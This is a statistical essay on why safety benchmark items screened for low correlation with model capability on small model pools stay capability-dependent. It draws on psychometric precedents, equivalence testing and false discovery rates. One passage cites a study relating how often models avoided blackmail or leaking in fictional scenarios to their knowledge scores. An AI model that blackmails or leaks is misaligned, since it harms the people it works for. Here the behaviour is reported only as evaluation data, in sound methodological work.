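The estimated loadings follow a normal distribution with mean 0.30 and standard deviation $\sqrt{0.0225+0.0286} \approx 0.226$. The keep band of ±0.10 runs from 1.77 to 0.89 standard deviations below that mean. With $\Phi$ for the standard normal distribution function, the share of items inside is

$$\Phi(-0.89) - \Phi(-1.77) \approx 0.188 - 0.038 = 0.150$$

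About 300 of the 2,000 items therefore pass, compared with the 175 that belong in the band. The average estimate among the 300 follows from the formula for the mean of a truncated normal distribution, where $\varphi$ is the normal density:

$$\bar x_{\text{kept}} = 0.30 - 0.226 \times \frac{\varphi(0.89)-\varphi(1.77)}{0.150} \approx 0.30 - 0.28 = 0.02$$

It is slightly above zero because more estimates fall in the upper half of the band than in the lower half. Since the expected loading is a linear function of the estimate, the same formula converts the average:

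$$\bar\lambda_{\text{kept}} = 0.30 + 0.44 \times (0.02 - 0.30) \approx 0.18$$

The 300 kept items have an average estimated loading of 0.02, but their true average is 0.18. The average candidate has a loading of 0.30, so the screen removed less than half of the dependence on capability, although on the pool it appears to have removed nearly all of it.

These figures use the same standard error for every item, but it is a little larger for items with loadings near zero (0.19 instead of 0.17). Letting it vary leaves the number of kept items near 300 and raises their average true loading from 0.18 to about 0.19.

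### More models or a narrower band

Adding models reduces $s^2$ and brings $B$ closer to 1. The table shows the effect on the same 2,000 items and the same band of ±0.10. The last row gives the result of a perfect screen.

| Models in the pool | Shrinkage factor $B$ | Expected loading at an estimate of 0 | Items kept | Average estimate of kept items | Average true loading of kept items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
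| 30 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 300 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 232 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 300 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 197 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| No error | 1 | 0 | 175 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The average estimate is misleading because it is lowest for the smallest pool, where the true average is highest. The number of kept items also falls as the pool grows, so a builder who judged screens by that number would prefer the one with the smallest pool, which is the worst.

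The pool sizes in the table assume independent models. If similarity between related models made the 30 models equivalent to only 20 independent ones, $B$ would drop to 0.34 and the kept items' true loadings would average 0.20. Shared error adds variation between pools. Suppose every item also loads 0.4 on a safety trait. If the trait's chance correlation with capability in this pool is one standard error below zero, about 430 items pass, with an average true loading of 0.20. If it is one standard error above zero, only about 170 pass, with an average of 0.13. An unusually large number of apparently capability-free items in a pool is therefore a reason for suspicion.

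With 30 models, narrowing the band hardly reduces the average true loading of the kept items. Halving the band to ±0.05 cuts the kept set to about 147 items and lowers their average true loading only from 0.18 to 0.17. Doubling it to ±0.20 admits about 630 items and raises the average to 0.20. However narrow the band, the average cannot fall below 0.17, the expected loading of an item estimated at exactly zero. To get an expected loading of zero, the builder would have to select items with estimates around −0.38, an idea related to shrinkage estimates. With 300 models, halving the band helps more, lowering the average true loading from 0.06 to 0.04, but it removes more than half the items.

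### When the bias changes sign

The bias formula contains the difference between $\mu$ and the estimate, so in a band centred on zero, the direction of the bias depends on whether the candidate items correlate positively or negatively with capability on average.

If $\mu$ is positive, the kept items' true loadings are higher on average than their estimates. If $\mu$ is −0.30, every number in the example changes sign. The kept items' estimates then average −0.02 and their true loadings −0.18, so capable models will score worse on the benchmark than the builder expects. In both cases the screen understates how strongly the items depend on capability. The bias is roughly proportional to $\mu$ if the other numbers stay the same. With $\mu = 0.10$, the kept items' true loadings average 0.06 and their estimates 0.01.

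When $\mu$ is zero, positive and negative errors balance and the kept items are unbiased on average, but their true loadings are more scattered than their estimates. In the running example with $\mu$ moved to zero, the estimates for the kept items have a standard deviation of about 0.06 because the band limits their spread, while the true loadings have a standard deviation of about 0.11. An average over many such items is nearly unrelated to capability, but a small subset, or a subscale on one topic, may not be.

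Tweedie's formula, which Herbert Robbins first reported in 1956, gives the direction without assuming that the true loadings are normally distributed. If $f(x)$ is the density of the estimated loadings, in effect a smoothed histogram of them, then

$$\mathrm{E}[\lambda \mid x] = x + s^2\,\frac{f'(x)}{f(x)}$$

The bias at zero has the same sign as the slope of the histogram of estimated loadings there. If the histogram rises from left to right through the keep band, estimation error has moved more items into the band from the right than from the left, and the kept items' true loadings are higher on average than their estimates. A builder can check the slope by plotting the estimates before applying the screen.

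The slope of the histogram can be misleading when the candidates are a mixture of groups. Suppose that 1,000 items have loadings centred on +0.30 and another 1,000 have loadings centred on −0.30. The histogram is symmetric, with a dip at zero, so its slope there is flat. Among items with an estimate of zero, the average bias is zero, but the expected loading is +0.17 for items from the first group and −0.17 for items from the second. Brennan makes the same point about people, who have as many regressed scores as groups they belong to. For safety items, the sensible groups are kinds of behaviour, and if a builder later drops or reweights one kind, the biases will no longer cancel.

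Some safety measurements correlate positively with capability, and others correlate negatively. Desai and colleagues found strong negative correlations between capability benchmarks and benchmarks of privacy and unsafe behaviour. Their unsafe-behaviour group includes tests of sycophancy and of knowledge that could help someone build weapons, where a more capable model has more dangerous knowledge to reveal. Across 21 models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.44 between how often a model avoided blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios and its composite score on two knowledge tests.

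The sign and size can vary within one benchmark. Specificity on R-Judge, the test of judging agent transcripts, depends only on the harmless transcripts, and its correlation with MMLU was 0.16 on the larger set of models. For balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to harmless and unsafe transcripts, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71. Judging unsafe transcripts therefore seems to depend much more on knowledge than judging harmless ones does. Using one $\mu$ to screen both kinds would understate the bias for the unsafe transcripts and overstate it for the harmless ones.

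### What happens to the total score

A benchmark usually reports an average over its items, and the covariance of an average with capability is the average of the items' covariances. Suppose that the builder standardises the 300 kept items before averaging them, and that each also loads 0.4 on a common safety trait unrelated to capability. On the pool, the score's covariance with capability is the average estimated loading, 0.019, because the screen admitted only items with small estimates. The trait contributes $0.4^2 = 0.16$ to the score's variance, and what is peculiar to the 300 items adds about 0.003. The score's correlation with capability on the pool is therefore $0.019/\sqrt{0.019^2+0.16+0.003} \approx 0.05$. On new models the covariance is the average true loading, 0.176 before rounding, and the correlation becomes

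$$\frac{0.176}{\sqrt{0.176^2 + 0.16 + 0.003}} \approx 0.40$$

Without any screen, the average score on all 2,000 items would correlate with capability at 0.60. Screening on 30 models lowers this to 0.40, the threshold below which Ren and colleagues call a benchmark's correlation with capability low. Screening on 100 models would lower it to 0.25, on 300 models to 0.16, and a perfect screen would lower it to 0.09.

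The flat total on the pool is therefore not evidence that the screen worked. The builder chose items whose covariances with capability were close to zero on these particular models, and the total's covariance with capability is the sum of those item covariances. The total would be almost as flat if all 2,000 candidates had a true loading of 0.30 and their estimates differed only by chance.

The size of the rise depends on how much the common safety trait lowers the correlation. If the items shared only capability, the average of the kept set would correlate with capability at 0.95 on new models. Even on the pool, averaging would leave little other variance, so the correlation would be about 0.3, which would give the builder some warning. The safety trait, which the benchmark is supposed to measure, makes the remaining dependence on capability harder to notice on the pool.

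### Nobody has published the distribution of loadings

All these results depend heavily on $\mu$ and $\tau$, whose values in the running example are invented. If $\tau$ were 0.05 instead of 0.15, items would hardly differ in their dependence on capability, and an item estimated at zero would have an expected loading of 0.28. Screening would then select items almost at random. If $\tau$ were 0.30, the expected loading would be only 0.07.

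No study seems to have published the distribution of item-level correlations with capability for a safety benchmark. The closest data are for capability items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* correlates each item with the models' total score on the rest of the same test, using 66 models on 567 items of MMLU and 72 newer models on 1,000 items of MMLU-Pro, a harder version. One MMLU item had a correlation of 0.84, while others were near zero or negative. This spread suggests that correlations can vary widely within one test, which would favour a large $\tau$. But a general-knowledge question should track general capability by design, so the average correlation in these tests is weak evidence about $\mu$ for requests to help with fraud.

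Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, plot the distribution of item discrimination on six safety benchmarks. The standard deviation ranges from 46% of the mean on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 plainly harmful prompts, to 97% on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons. Discrimination here is relative to each benchmark's own safety trait, so an item with high discrimination may depend strongly on capability or not at all. WMDP counts a correct answer as unsafe, so its safety trait is presumably close to a lack of biological knowledge, and its most discriminating items should have strongly negative capability loadings. The other benchmarks don't allow a similar inference. On one of them, a collection of adversarial dialogues from Anthropic, 67 of the 77 models scored above 0.95, which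 leaves little variation from which to estimate loadings.

Desai and colleagues publicly released item-level scores for 53 models on both capability and safety benchmarks, so anyone can compute a capability score for each model and correlate it with each safety item. The mean of those correlations estimates $\mu$. Their variance estimates $\tau^2 + s^2$, because the correlations vary through estimation error as well as real differences between items, so the analyst has to subtract $s^2$ to get $\tau^2$. In the running example, subtracting 0.029 from 0.051 leaves 0.0225.

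The subtraction is sensitive to the assumed error. If the 30 models carried only as much information as 20 independent ones, the variance of the estimates would be about 0.066. An analyst who still subtracted 0.029 would estimate $\tau^2$ as 0.037 and $B$ as 0.57, when the true $B$ was 0.34, and would expect much less regression than new models would show. Shared error also shifts the estimate of $\mu$, and adding items does not reduce that shift. Both cautions would apply to estimates from Desai and colleagues' 53 models, many of which are related. Those estimates would also need separate values of $\mu$ and $\tau$ for each kind of safety behaviour.

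## What happened when tests were built from items chosen on noisy statistics

No published capability screen is available to re-test, so the evidence has to come from other kinds of test. Psychologists chose test items by their estimated correlations long before language models existed, and some checked how the chosen items performed afterwards. Most wanted items with high estimates rather than estimates near zero, but the underlying error is the same. Researchers have now measured it on AI safety items too.

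### Cureton's random answers

In 1950 the psychologist Edward Cureton published a short paper, *Validity, Reliability, and Baloney*. According to a colleague's summary quoted in Gelman (2009), *A longstanding principle in statistics*, Cureton asked how a test builder should interpret a test's validity (its correlation with whatever it should predict) when it is calculated from the same data used to select the items. He used a test with random answers and kept the items that happened to correlate with students' grades. Together, those items looked like a valid test.

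It is easy to see how this happens with invented numbers. Suppose 30 students answer 100 questions by tossing a coin. Every question has a true correlation of zero with their grades, but with 30 students the estimates have a standard error of 0.19. The 20 highest estimates average about 0.26. The earlier formula for an average of many items then gives the correlation between grades and the total score on those 20 questions:

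$$\frac{20 \times 0.26}{\sqrt{20^2 \times 0.26^2 + 20\,(1-0.26^2)}} \approx 0.77$$

In a new class the expected correlation is zero.

Cureton's items seemed highly valid but had no validity. A capability screen can produce the opposite error, making items seem unrelated to capability when they depend on it. Suppose all 2,000 candidates in the running example had a true loading of exactly 0.30, so that no item was better than any other. On 30 models, about 220 items would still fall inside the keep band, with an average estimate of 0.03.

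Psychologists had worried about this for some time, according to *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (de Rooij, Pratiwi and colleagues, 2019). In 1931 Selmer Larson warned that a regression's correlation with its target is "deceptively large" on the data used to fit it. At a 1950 symposium, Charles Mosier insisted that predictor weights derived from one sample must be tested on another. Cureton, who also spoke there, wrote that ordinary regression "fits the errors as well as the systematic trends", and he expected equal weights to do better in a second sample.

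Mosier's rule applies to a screened benchmark even if its builder averages the kept items equally and never runs a regression. In screening, the builder uses the model pool to give every candidate item a weight of 1 or 0.

Similar errors have turned up in brain imaging. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) questioned studies that reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality scores. Researchers who pick the small regions of a brain scan that correlate best with personality, then report the correlation in those same regions, will get a figure that is too high. Vul and colleagues became suspicious because the reported correlations were higher than such noisy measurements should allow. For example, two measures that each have a reliability of 0.7 should not correlate above 0.7,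 even if the traits behind them are identical. Screening items for low correlation with capability gives no such clue, because noise limits how high a correlation should be but doesn't make a low one implausible.

### Tests that overstated their own precision

Psychometricians call this kind of error capitalization on chance. Olea, Barrada and colleagues (2012) give a routine example in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*. A test builder who keeps the items that correlate best with the rest of a test is more likely to keep items whose correlations were overestimated. Scores from the next group of test-takers are then less reliable than the first results indicated.

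In item response theory, the error affects how precise a test appears to be. An item's information expresses how much a response to it narrows down a test-taker's ability $\theta$. Under the two-parameter model it is

$$I_j(\theta) = a_j^2\,P_j(\theta)\,\big(1-P_j(\theta)\big)$$

where $P_j(\theta)$ is the probability of passing item $j$ and $a_j$ is its discrimination. The test's information is the sum over its items, and the standard error of the estimated ability is one divided by the square root of that sum. Because discrimination is squared, an overestimate of 20% makes an item look 44% more informative than it is for a test-taker right at its difficulty. A builder who looks for informative items will therefore tend to pick overestimated ones.

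Olea and colleagues trace the study of this problem to Frederic Lord in 1980 and to Ronald Hambleton and colleagues in the early 1990s. Hambleton's group found that the problem grew worse when fewer people had taken the items beforehand (they used samples as small as 400) and when the test builder had more items to choose from.

Adaptive tests are especially prone to this problem. In these tests, a computer chooses each new item to suit the test-taker's estimated ability so far, usually the item that gives the most information at that level. Wim van der Linden and Cees Glas studied this in 2000 with simulations based on an English test from Dutch schools. Their program most often chose the items with the least accurate parameter estimates, particularly those estimated from only 250 people. It hardly ever chose items with below-average discrimination. Under some conditions, drawing a 20-item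 test from a bank of 1,200 items produced less accurate ability estimates than drawing it from a smaller bank.

A capability screen is also more likely to keep items whose correlation with capability is estimated inaccurately, which is why more items pass when the pool of models is small. If some models never ran certain items, the items with the most missing results are therefore more likely to be kept.

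Olea and colleagues measured the overstatement in more detail. They modelled their items on an English grammar test that employers use in hiring, and simulated the answers so they knew the true parameters. They created banks of 197 and 788 items, estimated the parameters from 500, 1,000 or 2,000 simulated people, and then ran adaptive tests of 20 to 40 items. For comparison, they ran tests of the same length with items drawn at random.

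The estimated discriminations correlated with the true ones at about 0.73 with 500 people and 0.83 with 1,000. In the running example, the correlation is $\sqrt{0.44} \approx 0.66$, which is surprisingly close for only 30 models. But that example assumes exact pass rates, whereas each simulated person gave a single right or wrong answer to each item. The number of test-takers is a poor guide to the quality of the estimates unless one also knows how noisy the responses are and how much the items really differ.

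In the random tests, about half of the items had overestimated discriminations, as expected. In the adaptive tests, the share rose above 90% at some ability levels when the program chose from the larger bank using estimates from 500 people. This led the program to overstate the test's information by about 30% over the middle range of ability, and by nearly 40% at worst. With estimates from 1,000 people, the overstatement was between 12% and 24%. At 40%, a 20-item test would appear as precise as a test of 28 such items.

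The adaptive tests still worked. Their actual errors in estimating ability were hardly any larger with 500 people than with 1,000 over most of the middle range, and they remained more accurate than random tests of the same length. But anyone who relied on the stated precision would trust the scores too much. Similarly, the capability screen in the running example makes the benchmark less dependent on capability, but by much less than the results on the model pool suggest.

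Olea and colleagues also tried choosing items by difficulty alone. This almost eliminated the overstatement, because the program no longer used the estimates that were causing it, but it made the ability estimates less accurate. They also tested a compromise in which the program starts with nearly random choices and gradually gives more weight to information. This usually lowered the share of overestimated items by 5% to 10% without this loss of accuracy, but much of the problem remained. All these results came from estimates that already used priors, so a prior doesn't remove the bias automatically.

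### Safety items re-tested on other models

Rivera and colleagues made the closest measurement on AI safety items, using a split-half comparison. The 25 items that discriminated most in one half of the data retained 28% of their discrimination in the other half on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Adding priors on the discriminations and on a second parameter related to difficulty raised retention to 68% and 76%. All four numbers are averages over ten random splits.

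The priors barely changed most of the estimates, so much of the original loss must have come from a few extreme ones. A builder who picks the top 25 items will pick those. The builder might still conclude that the fit was fine, because most of the estimates would look normal in a histogram.

The 68% retention figure also overstates how much of their advantage over the average item the top 25 kept, because even items chosen at random would have some discrimination. If the average item had half the fitted discrimination of the top 25, for example, the top 25 would retain 50% even if they turned out to be no better than average. Retention of 68% would then mean that they had kept 18 points of a 50-point lead, or 36% of it.

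Rivera and colleagues then tested whether short tests made of chosen items do their job on new models. They fitted the items and made their choices on three quarters of the models, used the remaining quarter to check the results, and repeated this for 20 random splits. The aim was to predict a model's full score from 25 items. These are the typical errors, on a scale where scores run from 0 to 1:

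| Trait | Chosen items | Random items |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 |

Choosing items helped, though hardly at all for contextual harm, the trait that AdvBench helps to define. For a score combining all eight benchmarks, the fixed set of chosen items beat random items in tests of 10 to 50 items, but random items did better in longer tests.

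These results are encouraging for shortening benchmarks, but less so for screening out capability. An item that only seemed discriminating wastes a place in a short test and does little other harm. But if a capability screen keeps an item that only seemed unrelated to capability, that item makes the total score depend partly on capability, and averaging does not cancel the effect.

It matters that Rivera and colleagues split the models as well as the responses. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a questionnaire for language models, built from 240 candidate items. Its developers ran every item 30 times on each of 25 models. As preregistered, they chose items using the first 15 runs of each model and checked the result on the other 15. They acknowledged that 25 models are very few by the standards of human testing, and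 they weighted the data so that 15 runs of one model did not count as 15 independent test-takers.

Splitting the responses by run can reveal items that looked good because of a lucky batch of responses, but not items that looked good because of which 25 models were available, since both halves contain the same models. In the running example, the pass rates are practically exact, so the kept items would have almost the same estimated loadings in both halves and the check would reveal no problem.

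### High estimates and estimates near zero

The percentages these studies report cannot be applied directly to a capability screen, because a retention percentage makes little sense for a loading that is supposed to be zero. Suppose the builder in the running example wanted items that track capability and kept the 300 with the highest estimated loadings. Their estimates would average 0.65 and their true loadings about 0.46, so they would retain 70% of their estimated value. The 300 items the capability screen keeps have an average estimate of 0.02 and an average true loading of 0.18, about nine times the estimate.

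The two errors are similar in size, 0.20 for the highest items and 0.16 for those near zero. Both groups of estimates lie far from the candidate items' average loading of 0.30, and in both cases 56% of that distance is noise. A test builder needs to know this share, which depends on the shrinkage factor. That factor would have to come from estimated capability loadings, because the same items' discriminations could be much more or much less reliable than their loadings.

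Olea and colleagues, like Hambleton's group before them, found more capitalization on chance with a larger item bank. This happens when a builder picks a fixed number of the highest estimates, because a larger bank contains more extreme errors. The effect also doesn't apply when a safety benchmark keeps items whose estimates fall within a fixed band, since the average bias is then the same however many candidates there are. Even if the builder kept only the 300 estimates closest to zero out of 20,000, the true loadings of those items would average about 0.17, almost the same as before.

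### Questionnaire items with low social desirability

Personality testing is a closer precedent, because psychologists have looked for items that have a low correlation with social desirability, the tendency to agree with statements that make one look good. A questionnaire about orderliness, for instance, may partly measure how much someone wants to seem orderly. Social desirability plays the same role in a questionnaire as capability does in a safety benchmark.

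Douglas Jackson, who developed the Personality Research Form, dealt with it by means of a differential reliability index. For item $j$ this is

$$D_j = \sqrt{r_{jT}^2 - r_{jD}^2}$$

where $r_{jT}$ is the item's correlation with the scale it belongs to and $r_{jD}$ its correlation with a separate scale of social desirability. Items with a high index are supposed to measure their own trait well and desirability little.

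Sampling error can inflate the index by lowering an item's estimated correlation with desirability or by raising its estimated correlation with its own scale. An item whose true correlations are 0.5 with its own scale and 0.3 with desirability has an index of 0.40. If a sample puts the correlation with desirability at 0.1, the index rises to 0.49. If the sample instead puts the correlation with its own scale at 0.6 and leaves the other at 0.3, the index rises to 0.52. A test builder who keeps the items with the highest index will therefore pick up both kinds of error, and should expect the items to have a lower index in a new sample of people.

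But questionnaire builders can recruit far more people than there are models. If the candidate items' correlations with desirability were spread like the loadings in the running example, screening the items on 300 people would leave a true average correlation of 0.06 instead of 0.18. So if a questionnaire screened on hundreds of people stays free of desirability in new samples, that is weak evidence that a safety benchmark screened on 30 models will stay free of capability.

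One clear advantage of Jackson's index over a plain capability screen is that it penalises noisy items. Suppose an item's true pass rate correlates at 0.7 with a safety trait and at 0.6 with capability, and that the builder collects a single response per model, as in the earlier example of attenuation. Noise multiplies both correlations by 0.44. The capability correlation falls to 0.26, so a capability screen is more likely to keep the item. The index shrinks by the same factor, from 0.36 to 0.16, which makes the item less likely to be chosen on the index. Items that nearly every model passes also tend to score badly on the index, because they correlate with almost nothing.

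To use the index, a builder would need a trustworthy score for the safety trait, preferably from other items, and the estimated correlation with that score would also be subject to error on a small pool. A high index also does not guarantee a low dependence on capability. An item that correlates at 0.8 with safety and 0.4 with capability has an index of 0.69, while an item that correlates at 0.5 with safety and not at all with capability has an index of 0.5. A benchmark made up of items like the first would correlate with capability at 0.40 or more, so the builder would still need a keep band as well.

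## How many kept items are false keeps when thousands are screened

A kept item is a false keep if its true capability loading lies outside the keep band. The false-keep proportion is the share of kept items that are false keeps. In the running example it is about 75%, which can't be worked out from the 300 kept items' average true loading of 0.18 alone.

The figure follows from the regression formula, which gives an item estimated at exactly zero an expected true loading of 0.17, with a standard deviation of 0.11. Such an item has a 26% chance of a true loading within ±0.10. The chance is 39% at the lower edge of the band and 16% at the upper edge, where more of the kept items lie. The average over all kept items is 25%.

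| True loading | Kept | Dropped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within ±0.10 | 74 | 101 | 175 |
| Outside ±0.10 | 226 | 1,599 | 1,825 |
| Total | 300 | 1,700 | 2,000 |

The screen does better than picking at random, which would give a set with only about 9% flat items (those truly within the band). But it discards more than half of the flat items. Some false keeps do little harm, because an item with a true loading of 0.11 counts the same as one at 0.40. Many do more harm, since about 125 of the 300 kept items have a true loading above 0.20, and about 40 are above 0.30, the average for an unscreened candidate.

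The false-keep proportion would fall to 53% with 100 models and to 32% with 300. With 300 models, most false keeps lie just outside the band, and only about three of the 197 kept items have a true loading above 0.20. Narrowing the band with 30 models makes almost no difference, because 74% of the items estimated within ±0.05 are still false keeps. Screening 20,000 candidates would give the same proportion but more than 2,200 false keeps.

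### Keeping items that are "not significantly correlated"

A builder who distrusts a hand-picked band might instead run the standard significance test on each item, with the null hypothesis that its loading is zero. The builder would then drop the items with a significant correlation and keep the rest.

With 30 models, a correlation is significant at the 5% level only if its absolute value exceeds about 0.36. The rule therefore keeps items with estimated correlations between about −0.36 and 0.36, and an item with a true loading of 0.3 is kept about 64% of the time. In the running example, the rule would keep about 1,200 of the 2,000 items, of which roughly 165 are flat, so the false-keep proportion rises to 86%.

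The band also widens when fewer models are tested. It would be ±0.14 with 192 models and ±0.55 with 13, so a builder who follows this rule gets a larger benchmark by testing fewer models. Goertzen and Cribbie (2010), in *Detecting a Lack of Association*, simulated the same mistake in psychology, where researchers treat a nonsignificant correlation as evidence of no association. When the true correlation was 0.2, the result was nonsignificant in 71% of samples of 50 people and in about half of samples of 100. With three people, they note, a researcher would declare "no association" almost every time.

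Correcting for the number of tests produces more false keeps. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests to limit the chance of even one false alarm. This makes sense when an alarm is a claimed discovery, but in a capability screen an alarm removes an item, so the correction keeps more items. With 2,000 tests, the significance level becomes 0.000025, the builder drops an item only if its estimated correlation exceeds about 0.69, and more than 1,900 candidates stay.

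Wang and colleagues avoided this error when, after adjusting for general knowledge, they found no significant link between three agent-safety scores and success at ordinary tasks. With about 20 models, they had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was at least 0.62. They concluded that the null result "does not establish discriminant validity", meaning it didn't show that the safety scores were unaffected by task ability.

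Developers of exams for people have long faced a version of this problem when they screen items for bias. An item is biased if people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. Casabianca and Lewis (2018), in *Statistical Equivalence Testing Approaches for Mantel–Haenszel DIF Analysis*, point out that test developers normally keep an item when there is too little evidence of bias. They propose the stricter rule of keeping an item only if there is evidence that its bias is small.

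### Testing whether a loading is small

To get such evidence, the builder swaps the hypotheses. The null hypothesis becomes that the item does depend on capability, with a loading of at least some margin $\delta$ in size:

$$H_0: |\lambda_j| \ge \delta \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: |\lambda_j| < \delta$$

This is an equivalence test. Drug regulators' statisticians developed the idea to check that a cheaper medicine works about as well as an established one. The usual form consists of two one-sided tests. One asks whether the estimate is far enough below $+\delta$, the other whether it is far enough above $-\delta$, and the item passes only if both reject. On Fisher's $z$ scale, with $\zeta_\delta = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1+\delta}{1-\delta}$, the larger of the two p-values is

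$$p_j = \Phi\!\big(\sqrt{M-3}\;(|z_j| - \zeta_\delta)\big)$$

The equivalence test's p-value is the chance of an estimate at least this far inside the margin if the true loading were exactly at the margin. Equivalently, and more simply, an item passes at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for its loading lies wholly between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$. *Replication of "null results"* (2023) uses this form of the rule to re-examine effects that replication projects had treated as null results.

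Suppose the builder chooses $\delta = 0.2$, which is generous. If 100 items all had loadings of 0.2 and correlated at 0.3 after controlling for capability, as in an earlier example, their average would correlate with capability at 0.35. On the $z$ scale the margin is 0.203. The most favourable estimate is exactly zero, and it passes only if

$$0.203\,\sqrt{M-3} \ge 1.645 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad M \ge 69$$

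With 30 models the smallest possible p-value is 0.15, so no item can pass, whatever its results. Even at 69 models an item needs an estimate of almost exactly zero. For an 80% chance of passing a truly flat item, the builder needs 212 models. Shieh and Hutson (2021), in *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients*, calculated these numbers for several margins:

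| Margin $\delta$ | Fewest models at which an estimate of 0 can pass | Models for 80% power, true loading 0 | Models for 80% power, true loading 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 272 | 854 | impossible |
| 0.20 | 69 | 212 | 593 |
| 0.30 | 32 | 93 | 145 |

The last column matters because few items have a loading of exactly zero. Even the largest dataset in the public archive, with 252 models, is too small for a margin of 0.10, which would match the keep band. With the 192 models that Rivera and colleagues tested, a truly flat item would pass about 75% of the time at a margin of 0.2, if those models were independent.

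AI researchers already use the method where data are easier to get. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) calculates how many benchmark questions are needed to show that a compressed model's accuracy is within two percentage points of the original's. That number also grows without limit as the true difference approaches two points. Developers can enlarge that sample by writing more questions, but a larger sample for a capability screen requires more models.

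Shieh and Hutson consider the two one-sided tests too strict for small samples. They propose a test whose cutoffs let an item exactly at the margin pass 5% of the time at any sample size. With 25 models and a margin of 0.2, an item passes if its estimate is within 0.021 of zero. A truly flat item has only an 8% chance of passing, so the test gains little. At a margin of 0.10, it accepts estimates within ±0.015 when there are 25 models but only within ±0.010 when there are 100, so the rule is again more lenient with less data. For a benchmark builder, the two one-sided tests seem the better guide because they cannot pass any item at 30 models.

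Equivalence tests don't correct for attenuation, because the formula for $p_j$ accounts for the number of models but not for noise in the pass rates. The earlier item that nearly every model passes has a true correlation of 0.6 but an expected estimate of 0.11 from one response per model. With 300 models, it would pass the equivalence test at a margin of 0.2 about half the time. The builder has to correct the estimate for attenuation before testing and use the larger standard error that comes with the correction.

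### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

A test with a 5% error rate for each item can produce a much higher proportion of false keeps. In the running example, about 1,500 of the 2,000 candidates are unsuitable because their true loading is 0.2 or more. If the builder applied Shieh and Hutson's more lenient test to the 30 models, about 60 items would pass, and about four in ten of those would be false keeps. The proportion is this high because there are many unsuitable items and suitable ones seldom pass.

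Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a procedure in 1995 that limits the proportion directly. They called the average proportion of errors among a researcher's discoveries the false discovery rate. In a screen based on equivalence tests, a discovery is a kept item, and it is false if the item's loading is at least $\delta$ in size. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the equivalence p-value of each of the $m$ items and sort them from smallest to largest.
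2. Choose a level $q$, the average proportion of false keeps that is acceptable.
3. Compare the $k$-th smallest p-value with the threshold $kq/m$.
4. Find the largest $k$ at which the p-value is at or below its threshold, and keep the $k$ items with the smallest p-values.

The table applies it to ten invented items tested on 200 models, with $\delta = 0.2$ and $q = 10\%$. The four items left out have estimates of 0.15, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.33, and all of them fail.

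| Rank $k$ | Estimated loading | p-value | Threshold $kq/m$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.01 | keep |
| 2 | −0.03 | 0.008 | 0.02 | keep |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.031 | 0.03 | keep |
| 4 | −0.07 | 0.031 | 0.04 | keep |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.05 | drop |
| 6 | −0.12 | 0.124 | 0.06 | drop |

The item at rank 3 just misses its own threshold, but the builder keeps it because the item at rank 4 meets its threshold. If all ten items had loadings exactly at the margin, about $10 \times 0.031 = 0.31$ of them would have a p-value of 0.031 or less by chance. Four items do, so the estimated proportion of false keeps among them is at most $0.31/4$, or about 8%. Adding the item at rank 5 would raise the estimate to $0.75/5 = 15\%$, which is over the limit.

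With 30 models, the procedure at the same margin and level keeps none of the 2,000 items in the running example, because the smallest possible p-value is 0.15 and the highest threshold is 0.10. With 200 models, it would typically still keep nothing. A truly flat item would have a good chance of passing a single test at that size, but few candidates are flat, so the thresholds stay low. With 300 models, the procedure would keep about 90 items, and well under 1% of them would have a loading of 0.2 or more.

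That is far stricter than the 10% the builder asked for. With the same 300 models, the plain band of ±0.10 would keep 197 items, and only about 1.4% of them would have loadings of 0.2 or above. The procedure is so cautious because it calculates p-values as if every unsuitable item had a loading of exactly 0.2. Most of these items have higher loadings and rarely get an estimate near zero. To use that information, the builder has to account for the distribution of the candidates' loadings.

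### The local false discovery rate

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure gives one rate for a whole list. Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, describes a version for single cases. It assumes that a share $p_0$ of the cases are null and that their results have density $f_0$, while all the results together have density $f$. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a case with result $x$ is null is

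$$\mathrm{fdr}(x) = \frac{p_0\,f_0(x)}{f(x)}$$

Efron illustrates the local false discovery rate with 6,033 genes measured in 52 men with prostate cancer and 50 healthy men, where a null gene is equally active in both groups. Seventeen genes had test results in one narrow range. If the null genes followed their theoretical distribution, about 2.68 of them would fall in that range, so the local rate there is $2.68/17 = 0.16$.

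The same count works for a screen if "null" means that an item's loading lies outside the keep band. In the running example, about 29 items have estimates between −0.01 and 0.01, and about 21.5 of them have loadings outside the band, so the local rate there is 0.74. The rate is 0.84 at the top of the band and 0.61 at the bottom. The false-keep proportion of 75% is the average of the local rates over all kept items.

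Efron reports a gene only if its local rate is 0.20 or less, a cutoff he calls subjective. No item in the running example could meet this cutoff, because the lowest possible rate with 30 models is 0.37. An item reaches that rate only if its estimated correlation is around −0.38, far outside the band.

In Efron's problem the null cases all have the same true value, zero, so $f_0$ is known from theory. In a capability screen the null items have many different loadings, and $f_0$ depends on how those are distributed, particularly just outside the band. A builder who guesses that distribution wrongly will get the local rates wrong too. Equivalence tests avoid this problem by assuming the worst case, but they drop many good items as a result.

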